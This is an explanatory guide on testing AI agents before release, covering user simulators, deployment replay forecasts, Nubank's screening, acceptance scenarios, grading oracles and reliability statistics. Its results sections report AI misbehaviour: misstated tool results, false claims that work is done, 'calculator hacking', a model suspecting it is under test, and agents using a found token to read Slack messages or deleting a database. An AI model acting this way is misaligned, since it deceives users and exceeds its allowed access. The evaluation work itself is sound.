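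In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely agent rankings based on simulated users match rankings based on real ones. They had six simulators replay 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps, games and designs. They ranked nine agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, then compared the result with a ranking from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best simulator scored 0.67, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. The simulator with the best combined score for fidelity and ranking reached only 0.44, or 26 pairs.

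So the rankings are informative, but even the best simulator misranked about one pair of agents in six. Most of these mistakes probably involve agents that perform similarly, as two versions of the same agent usually do.

One replay shows how unequal bias can arise unintentionally. A user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both image files, while another gave only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its leniency helped only the agent that had failed.

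The researchers also created favouritism on purpose by telling the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and respond to it more warmly. None of four existing sets of measures for judging simulators detected this, including the one from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. Each conversation looked plausible on its own, and human raters who saw a normal and a biased replay side by side picked out the biased one with an accuracy of 0.53, when guessing would give 0.50.

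The favouritism did show up in the comparison with the ranking from real users, where Kendall's τ fell by 0.04. That is a small change, since swapping a single pair among nine agents moves τ by about 0.06, but a shop with two versions has only one pair, so a single error reverses its ranking. It also has no ranking from real users to compare against before release. The experiment does not show how often favouritism occurs naturally. It seems most likely when the same model simulates the users and runs one of the agents, because earlier research has found that language models tend to prefer their own writing.

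The refund agent is less exposed to the simulator's preferences than the agents in this experiment, which were scored on the simulated user's reactions, because a customer's warm words do not change the shop's ledger. A version the simulator favours could still benefit if the simulated customer gave it information sooner, so the shop should repeat the comparison with a simulating model from another developer. If the two versions change places in the ranking, the result depended on the simulator.

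Two simulators can agree because they share a fault, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues advise having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. A company whose agent is already in use can also compare simulated conversations with real ones, as Nubank has done. A few dozen conversations with people can show whether customers hold back facts that the simulated user volunteers, and whether the new version asks for them. Establishing whether version B is five points better would take roughly 1,500 conversations per version.

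## Replaying recorded use with a new version

Once the refund agent is in use, the shop can test the next version before release on messages from real customers, as short and muddled as they were written, so it no longer has to invent customers.

Users' recorded replies stop making sense once the new version asks something different from the original. OpenAI avoids this by cutting off each conversation at a user's message and having the new model write only the next response. Nubank uses past conversations to set up a simulator that generates new conversations.

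### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Sample. The developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.
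2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next response to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Look for new problems. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast. The developers add anything important to their list, fix the instructions of the language model that grades the responses, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast for live use.
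5. Check. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For the shop, a prefix might end after Maria Lopez has asked for her money back, the old version has asked who she is, and she has answered "Maria Lopez 60614". The new version continues from there and may make several tool calls before it replies. If it approves a refund that the policy excludes in 12 of 10,000 such tests, the shop can expect about 12 such approvals per 10,000 responses in live use, and can later check that forecast against the actual rate. The shop can't make this forecast from a success rate on hand-written scenarios, because nobody knows how often those scenarios will occur in live use.

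The new version continues from whatever the old one did before the cut, so in this example the test can't show whether it would have asked Maria to identify herself. Prefixes that contain only a customer's opening message do test that, and random sampling includes some of them. It is harder to catch a failure that builds up over several exchanges, such as an agent giving in once a customer has insisted four times. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts for ChatGPT, but that may not hold for an agent whose customers have money at stake.

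### How good the forecasts were

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have completed a task without doing so. The sample left out OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the results apply more to chats with some tool use than to agents that change records.

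The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

Replay's most favourable result was in predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. For harmful content, where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Across all the tracked categories, replay got the direction of these larger changes right 84% of the time.

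The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a model and a category. But even a crude forecast will correlate well, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and they mostly stay common or rare from one model to the next. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts, and about 0.87 when the old rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, are used as the forecast instead.

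The important comparison is therefore with assuming that nothing will change. The researchers had predicted that replay would do better than this, but it did not. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support their prediction (p = 0.66). Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. That split is partly inevitable, because assuming no change is bound to do well wherever little changed. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change.

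Five of the categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
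| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the most encouraging for anyone testing an agent. It covers misreported tool results, such as telling a customer that a refund went through when it didn't, and replay successfully predicted that these would triple. In the overall score, however, the poor forecast for false statements almost exactly cancelled out this success. Most of the remaining deficit came from the last row.

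Williams and colleagues call that behaviour calculator hacking. They forecast that it would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, about 21 times the forecast. A team that trusted the forecast would have stopped worrying about a problem that was getting worse. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5 in its announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but acknowledges that occasional large errors make any single forecast harder to trust.

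Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in step 3 can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed afterwards that the audit would have found it before release. It was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in that period, and it was unusually common. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

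### Separating changed traffic from a poor simulation

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulation differs from the live product. To tell these causes apart, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 after its release on prefixes from its own live conversations.

Let $r(5.4)$ be the real rate of some misbehaviour, $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it continues its own. Then

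$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side compares the forecast with reality. The first fraction after the equals sign has the same model and simulation in its numerator and denominator, so only the traffic differs. The last fraction has the same model and traffic in both, so any error there must come from the simulation.

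Suppose the shop forecasts 10 wrong refunds per 10,000 responses and then sees 40. It replays the new version on the new version's own conversations and gets 12. Changed traffic accounts for a factor of 1.2 (12 against 10), and simulation error accounts for a factor of 3.3 (40 against 12), so the shop should fix the simulation before it addresses the change in traffic. The two errors can also partly cancel when one raises the forecast and the other lowers it, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

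For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software to generate responses, a problem they say they have since fixed.

This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how customers will behave. But people probably used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. If the shop's new version can also cancel orders, customers will start asking for cancellations, and the old records will contain few useful examples.

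A team can check its simulation before release by replaying the current version on its own recorded conversations and comparing the result with the known failure rate. If the simulation can't reproduce the current agent's known behaviour, the team has little reason to trust its forecast for the next version. OpenAI ran this check with GPT-5.5 while preparing GPT-5.6 and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. Changes to the simulation can prevent the final check, which compares a forecast with what actually happened. The same document reports that OpenAI had changed its simulation too much since forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour to make that comparison fairly.

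The age of the records also matters. While a single model was in use, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing its instructions to the models during those weeks, so the variation did not come only from customers. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that sampling only the most recent ones might have been better.

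A team building its first agent has no records to replay. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work than in the rest. Those categories include misreporting tool results and claiming unfinished work is complete, which are among the failures the team most needs to know about.

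### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chatbot, because the records hold no results for tool calls that only the new version makes. Williams and colleagues worked on this problem with about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees. A second language model wrote the tool results, as in ToolEmu, but it had much more to go on than a description of the tools. The researchers gave it four aids:

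- The original run. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including failures such as a lost connection.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run many of the agent's commands there and report what actually happens.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's replies usually look like.
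- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge the shared prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing. Each aid also helped on its own.

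Such a judge can still accept a tool result that is plausible but wrong. The judge and the simulator were also built on the same model, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against that judge and refining the judge too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a figure of 42.6% with a newer judge, so the simulation still seems fairly realistic.

It is more useful to check whether the simulation reproduces known behaviour. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, it misbehaved at rates close to those in real use. OpenAI describes the difference as just about within the error bars.

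The original run helps least when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, and testers often most want to see those runs. The container avoids this problem because the code responds to whatever the agent does. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a copy of the order system, restored to its state when the prefix ends. If Maria's conversation stops after the old version has refunded her, the ledger has to show that refund. Otherwise, the new version will have good reason to pay her again.

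OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Both models continued the same 54,218 coding tasks, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. As with simulated customers, the comparison is fair only if the simulation's errors affect both models equally. They may not have here, since Astra's reasoning more often included the possibility that the model was in a test.

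Reading the flagged runs may be as useful as counting them. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. A check that looked only at whether the agent solved the problem could have passed this run.

The best sign that such forecasts work for agents comes from the previous release. Replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use.

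### How Nubank screens a new version

Nubank has to test its agents over more than a single response, because a customer asking for a new bank card may have to confirm an address and choose between cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests such agents with Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. The work began with Card Delivery, an agent that handles card delivery and replacement, and moved on to its successor, Card Management, which handles a wider range of requests and is the bank's busiest support agent in Brazil.

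Of 8,000 real Card Delivery conversations, half were used to set up the simulators and half were kept for comparison. Snowglobe can use such records to identify what customers ask for, how they write and how common each kind of request is. It then creates simulated customers who respond to the new version's replies, so a conversation can cover things that never came up with the old agent.

The drawback is that the customer's messages are no longer real. The median simulated customer wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for the median real customer. Almost a quarter of real conversations had only one message from the customer.

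The bank tests a change to an agent as follows:

1. State a hypothesis that could turn out false, such as that a new prompt will reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. Decide in advance what result the candidate must achieve.
2. Simulate conversations with the current version and grade them.
3. Simulate conversations with the candidate, using the same settings and the same graders.
4. If the candidate meets the standard, try it in a live A/B test, in which some customers get the candidate, others get the current version, and the bank compares the outcomes. If not, revise it and simulate again.

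With Card Management, the starting version made unnecessary transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions did worse, at 28.8%, 34.0% and 34.0%. A fourth brought the figure down to 16.0%.

In the live test that followed, Card Management's self-service rate was 4.90 percentage points higher than Card Delivery's. The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finished their business with the agent without asking for a person. Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of people who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was 36.69 points higher (95% interval 32.81 to 40.57).

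The bank then looked for a cheaper way to explore other models. It ran 29 configurations of open-weight models through more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In a live test, this model raised the self-service rate by another 8.82 percentage points over the model it replaced. Satisfaction showed no clear change, and the 95th-percentile response time fell by a quarter.

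Simulation also caught faults before they reached customers. Some tool calls failed, and one configuration lacked the parser that turns a model's text into tool calls, so the model could have requested a new card without anything happening. An engineer would probably have noticed the missing parser after a few ordinary test conversations. Qwen also failed a check on retrieving a card's status in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use, and the developers revised its prompt to reduce those failures. This is better evidence for simulation, because Qwen did well on other checks and a short trial could have missed the problem.

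### What the live tests compared

The A/B tests are strong evidence that Nubank's new agents served customers better than the old ones. They are much weaker evidence that simulation helped, because they compared agents, not testing methods. Card Management could do more than Card Delivery, which might account for much of the gain in satisfaction. A team that tested its changes by hand might have built an equally good agent.

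Nubank could test its screening by giving a small share of customers some versions that failed it. If those did as well as the versions that passed, the screening would be discarding good versions. Alcobaça and colleagues report no such test. A bank would hesitate to give customers an agent it expects to be worse, but it could limit the test to changes in how politely or briefly the agent writes.

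The claim that simulation made development 4.8 times faster has a similar weakness. Ten versions of Card Delivery took 212 days, and five versions of Card Management took 22 days. But the team built Card Management after learning from Card Delivery, and started with Card Delivery's prompts and tools.

A comparison of simulated and real results for four versions of Card Delivery gives more direct evidence. The researchers applied the same five checks to both and found a correlation of 0.74 between the failure scores. The simulator put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order. But four versions is a very small sample, and a random ordering would do at least that well one time in six.

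The pair the simulator ranked incorrectly was versions 1 and 3. With real customers, version 3 was clearly better, failing 36.3% of the checks compared with 40.8% for version 1. In simulation, version 3 failed 33.8% and version 1 failed 33.1%, so a team relying on the simulator would have seen no reason to release version 3.

The researchers also wrote a simpler simulator for comparison, with one language model prompted to play the customer and another to supply the tool results. It got only two of the six pairs right and ranked the best version last, which suggests that planning the mix of customers and keeping tool results consistent are worth the effort. But two of the sixteen authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the better-performing simulator, so someone without that interest should repeat the comparison on more versions. This conflict of interest matters less for the live results,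 because they measure what Nubank's customers did.

The tests are also limited because a language model generates the tool results without a database. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that the tests therefore don't cover delays, stored records or the behaviour of the bank's own systems. A similar test of the refund agent could miss a double payment.

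## Acceptance scenarios and the rule for passing

To catch a double payment, a test needs a ledger and a statement of what the ledger should show after the agent finishes. An acceptance test writes both into scenarios and adds a rule for passing.

### One scenario in full

A scenario for the broken kettle might look like this:

- Initial records: The date is 12 June. Maria Lopez, postcode 60614, has two orders. Order 4417 is a kettle for 40 dollars, delivered on 6 June, and order 4120 is a kettle for 25 dollars, delivered in February. Order 4418 belongs to someone else. None of these orders has a refund, and the outbox is empty.
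- User goal: Maria wants 40 dollars back on her original card because the newer kettle has a cracked base. She doesn't know the order number, and she gives her name and postcode only when the agent asks.
- Conditions: The payment system carries out the first refund request, but its reply gets lost and the runtime reports a timeout. The lookup tool shows the refund from then on. The run ends after 20 tool calls at most.
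- Permitted actions: The agent may look up Maria's orders, refund up to 40 dollars on order 4417, email the address on the order, and hand the conversation to a member of staff.
- Forbidden actions: The agent must not refund anything before Maria has identified herself, refund another order, repeat a refund request without checking whether the first one went through, reveal another customer's details, or announce a refund that no record confirms.
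- Required final state: The ledger shows exactly one refund of 40 dollars on order 4417, to the original card. The outbox holds one receipt for that amount. No other record has changed.

This still leaves the verdict on some endings unclear. Suppose the agent checks the order after the timeout, sees the refund, and hands Maria to a member of staff instead of sending the receipt. She has her money, but the outbox is empty. The shop could accept this as a second valid ending or count it as a failure, and either choice is reasonable as long as the scenario states it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* offers a good test for such gaps, which is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run.

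The same guide recommends writing a reference solution, a known run that passes every check, to prove that the task is possible. If a leading model fails every one of many runs, the task is more likely to be broken than the model. It is just as useful to write a few deliberately bad runs that should fail this scenario, such as a script that does nothing or one that refunds Maria twice.

### Where scenarios come from

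The shop can start by writing scenarios from its written requirements. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, the shop can write one scenario for day 29, one for day 31, and one in which the customer disputes the delivery date. The scenarios need to include requests the agent should refuse as well as ones it should grant. Otherwise, an agent that refunds everybody would get the best score.

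Requirements mostly describe what should happen, so the shop also needs to work backwards from possible harms. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists six kinds of risk and makes each a separate test objective: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. The framework grew out of work on an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software, so a shop whose agent moves money has to add the risks of taking actions, such as paying the wrong person, the wrong amount, or the right amount twice.

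Past incidents provide scenarios that testers might not have thought of. For example, the incident in which Replit's agent deleted a database can be turned into a scenario where the user has forbidden all changes and a query then comes back empty. The agent passes if it changes nothing. Anthropic advises new teams to look through their bug reports and support requests, and says that 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are a great start. These are enough to notice large improvements early on, but far too few to show that a failure is rare.

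Logs of past use provide realistic requests, but the old agent may have handled them incorrectly, so a person still has to write the required final state for each one.

The shop should report the agent's success rate on a random sample of recorded requests separately from its success rate on hazard scenarios. Dangerous requests will be rare in the random sample but make up nearly all of the hazard scenarios, so a combined rate would not show how well the agent serves ordinary customers or how it behaves under stress.

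### Deciding whether a run passed

In testing, an oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run succeeded. For the refund agent, the most useful oracle compares the final state with the required state. A program can make this comparison almost instantly and gets the same result every time.

Such checks are still sometimes wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts' verdicts differed from the official ones on 92 runs (18.5%).

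| Benchmark | How it decides | Runs reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Final database and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model compares the answer with expected claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the tool calls and state of a simulator | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

The benchmarks contain different tasks, so the table can't show which kind of oracle is best. Individual grading errors are more instructive. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred him to a person without returning anything. The agent passed because the expected database was also unchanged. In another, a customer cancelling two flights asked what her remaining flights cost. The agent carried out every action correctly and gave the right total, 708 dollars, but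 failed because the answer key required the text "1628", a total that included the flights she was cancelling.

Some BFCL runs failed because of punctuation or details irrelevant to the task. The shop can avoid this by comparing every order and payment exactly but ignoring the wording of the receipt.

Checking that the agent identified Maria before paying her requires a rule about its trajectory, which a program can apply to the list of tool calls. For example, the agent must not issue a refund before a successful identity check, or repeat a refund request without a lookup in between. The example refund task in Anthropic's guide requires an identity check, a refund of at most 100 dollars and a confirmation, all within ten turns. Trajectory rules work best when they forbid dangerous steps and otherwise let the agent choose how to complete the task.

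Acceptance scenarios should concentrate on calls that change records. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' runs on τ-bench with reference solutions. Each extra or missing call that changed a record reduced the odds of success by 55–96%, depending on the model and the type of task, while each extra or missing lookup reduced them by 1–19%. The difference is partly due to τ-bench grading the final database, but the result shows that an agent can make a few unnecessary lookups and still do the job.

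It is harder to write code that checks whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. A second language model can judge this, but its verdicts are less repeatable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The judge writes new criteria for each task on every run, but the agent's behaviour also varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the spread came from judging. The small number of tasks also widens the spread. If each task had an independent 69% chance of passing, scores from 23 runs would typically span about 18 percentage points.

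It seems sensible to let a judge assess tone and explanations but never overrule a failed check of the records. Vaghasiya and colleagues built their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, on this principle. Its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 it failed runs that the experts would have passed. This is a good result, but the designers evaluated their own benchmark on their own tasks.

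Expert review is usually the standard for judging the other methods, but it is slow. In the audit it took 10.8 minutes per task, so reading 3,000 runs at that speed would take 540 hours. People's time is better spent writing scenarios, checking failures, and reading a random sample of passes.

Whether an agent passes can depend on what the business deploying it wants. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic considers this better than the expected solution, but an airline might reasonably prefer an agent that doesn't use loopholes in its policy.

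### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a widely used benchmark can have errors in its answer key. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed τ-bench and found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. One answer key included a charge for two bags that should have been free. Another included a 150-dollar certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows compensation only if the passenger changes or cancels the booking. In several tasks the key accepted only one of the outcomes the policy allowed, such as one of two equally suitable sets of flights. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks also lists requests for dates in the past, which no agent could fulfil.

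Not every correction affects the result. One only removes unnecessary searches and a calculation from the reference solution, which would leave the final database the same. But together the corrections, which included clearer instructions, moved GPT-5 from last to first among the three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested. GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%.

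*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports similar errors in a benchmark of data-engineering tasks. Of 81 tasks that an agent had failed, 67 contained at least one benchmark error. In one, the agent calculated a growth rate of 0.0441 and the answer key had 4.41, the same figure as a percentage. The agent had also made mistakes in 55 of the 67 tasks, so correcting the benchmark raised the agent's score only from 22.7% to 32.5%.

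A shop that investigates only failures will find the errors that lower its agent's score and miss the ones that raise it. Every correction will then raise the score, even if the agent deserves a lower one. Cuadron and colleagues avoided this by reviewing every task, which is manageable for a shop with 50 scenarios.

### Rewording the request

Writing the correct final state for each scenario takes work, but metamorphic testing lets the tester reuse that state for variations of the scenario. The tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the outcome and checks that the outcome stays the same. For example, if Maria's request leads to one refund of 40 dollars, the same request in different words must do the same.

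Gupta applies this idea to agents by comparing final states instead of texts, so the agent may use different steps and different words. His changes to the request include these:

- using synonyms or a complete paraphrase
- giving the same facts in a different order
- adding something irrelevant, such as what Maria was cooking when she noticed the crack
- including a correction: "the 25 dollar one, sorry, the 40 dollar one"
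- writing a date differently, such as "six days ago" for 6 June

Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and in 141 (88.1%) with a mixture of such changes. The experiment used only 20 tasks and an older model, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models on more tasks. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times as a hurried customer might, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. They then divided each agent's success rate on the rewritten requests by its rate on the originals. Sensitivity to rewording still varied widely between models, and many handled tool failures better than casually written requests. Princeton University's page lists ratios from 0.74 to 1.00 for 13 agents on the corrected airline tasks. A ratio of 0.74 means the agent's success rate was about a quarter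 lower on the rewritten requests.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes some 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, warns that a paraphrase can change the meaning of a request and that two different outputs can both be acceptable. In one sample rewording from Rabanser and colleagues, a traveller who would like to leave after 11 AM becomes one who wants "nothing before 11 AM". A flight at exactly 11:00 fits only the reworded request. Similarly, dropping "on my original card" from a refund request would make store credit seem acceptable. A person should therefore read the reworded requests before using them.

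A single mismatch between two runs also proves little, because the agent might have behaved differently even with identical wording. The shop has to run each version several times and compare the success rates.

### Succeeding every time

Suppose the agent gives the right refund for a broken kettle nine times out of ten. If eight customers report broken kettles, the chance that all eight get the right refund is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43.

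This is pass^k for $k = 8$, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs of the same task. For a set of $T$ tasks with independent runs, where $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

Two agents with the same average can have very different values. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.43. Another might always succeed on half the tasks and succeed 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is

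$$\frac{1.0^8 + 0.8^8}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.168}{2} \approx 0.58.$$

The second agent is also easier to deploy, because once the shop knows which kinds of request cause trouble, it can send those to its staff and let the agent handle the rest.

Estimating pass^8 requires at least eight runs per scenario, and preferably more. If the agent passes nine of ten runs, a random choice of eight of those runs leaves out the failed one with probability 2/10, so the estimate is 0.2. In general, with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Raising the observed rate of 0.9 to the eighth power would give 0.43, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

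A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. It suits tasks where failed attempts can be discarded, as when a programmer keeps one good draft out of ten, but not tasks where a failure has lasting effects, such as a shop's refund to the wrong customer.

The most thorough study of how consistently agents succeed comes from Princeton University. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions:

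- consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost
- robustness: whether the agent copes with new wording, changed data formats and failing tools
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks without known errors and at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The consistency of outcomes on a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent scores 1 if it passes all five runs or fails all five, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three.

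Outcome consistency was low across the models. On Princeton's page of 13 agents, scores for the airline tasks ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. These figures are approximate because the page is undated and the researchers corrected the formula after an early version of the paper. One agent succeeded in only 32% of runs but scored 0.69 for consistency, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks. A consistency score is therefore useful only alongside a success rate.

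Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always use the same one. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks, which are closer to the refund agent's work, but hardly at all on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this problem would disappear if models improved enough to always be right, since they would then also be perfectly consistent, but argue that agents are still far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks. That seems right for the agents they tested, although models released since May 2026 may be closer. The study also includes only 26 airline tasks and one runtime per benchmark, so a shop can't use it to determine how consistent its own agent is.

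### What a clean record proves

If the agent completes 300 runs without a forbidden action, its true rate of forbidden actions could still be above zero. Let $p$ be the probability of one in a single run. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

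Fifty clean runs rule out only forbidden-action rates above about 6%, while 300 rule out rates above about 1%. If the shop will tolerate at most one forbidden action in 1,000 runs, it needs about 3,000 clean runs.

The bound depends on what share of forbidden actions the oracle detects. If the trajectory rules catch only half of them, $n$ runs with none detected give an upper bound of $6/n$. The bound also applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. Three thousand clean runs of the kettle scenario are evidence about how the agent handles broken kettles and lost replies, but not about how it handles a customer who uses someone else's name.

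Simulating a hazard in every run can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the payment system's reply gets lost in one of every 200 real refunds, and 3,000 clean runs with a lost reply show that the agent pays twice in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. Double payments from this cause should then happen in fewer than one in 200,000 real refunds. Testing ordinary refunds would take about 600,000 clean runs to establish the same limit. This works only if the shop knows how often replies get lost and the simulated failure resembles the real one.

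A rule that requires 3,000 clean runs will also reject some good agents. An agent that takes a forbidden action once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, has only a 74% chance of passing.

### Accept, reject or undecided

A simple pass mark creates false certainty. If the shop requires a 90% success rate and the agent succeeds in 93% of test runs, the true rate could still be below 90%. A better rule calculates a confidence interval, a range of true success rates compatible with the results, and has three possible outcomes:

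- Accept if the whole interval is above the required rate.
- Reject if the whole interval is below it.
- Otherwise the result is undecided, and the agent stays out of live use until more evidence arrives.

Suppose the shop requires 90% on ordinary refunds. It plans to run 200 different requests once each, and to add another 600 if the first batch doesn't settle the matter. Looking at the results twice gives chance two opportunities to mislead, so the shop uses a 97.5% interval each time, which keeps the total risk of a misleading interval at about 5%. With an observed success rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives

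$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 2.24 for 97.5% confidence.

The agent succeeds in 186 of the first 200 runs, or 93%. The interval, 87.8% to 96.1%, includes 90%, so the result is undecided. The shop runs the other 600 requests, bringing the total to 744 successes in 800. The rate is still 93%, but the interval has narrowed to between 90.7% and 94.8%, so the shop accepts the agent on this measure. If the agent had succeeded in only 160 of the first 200 runs, the interval would have been 73.0% to 85.6%, and the shop could have rejected it without running the rest.

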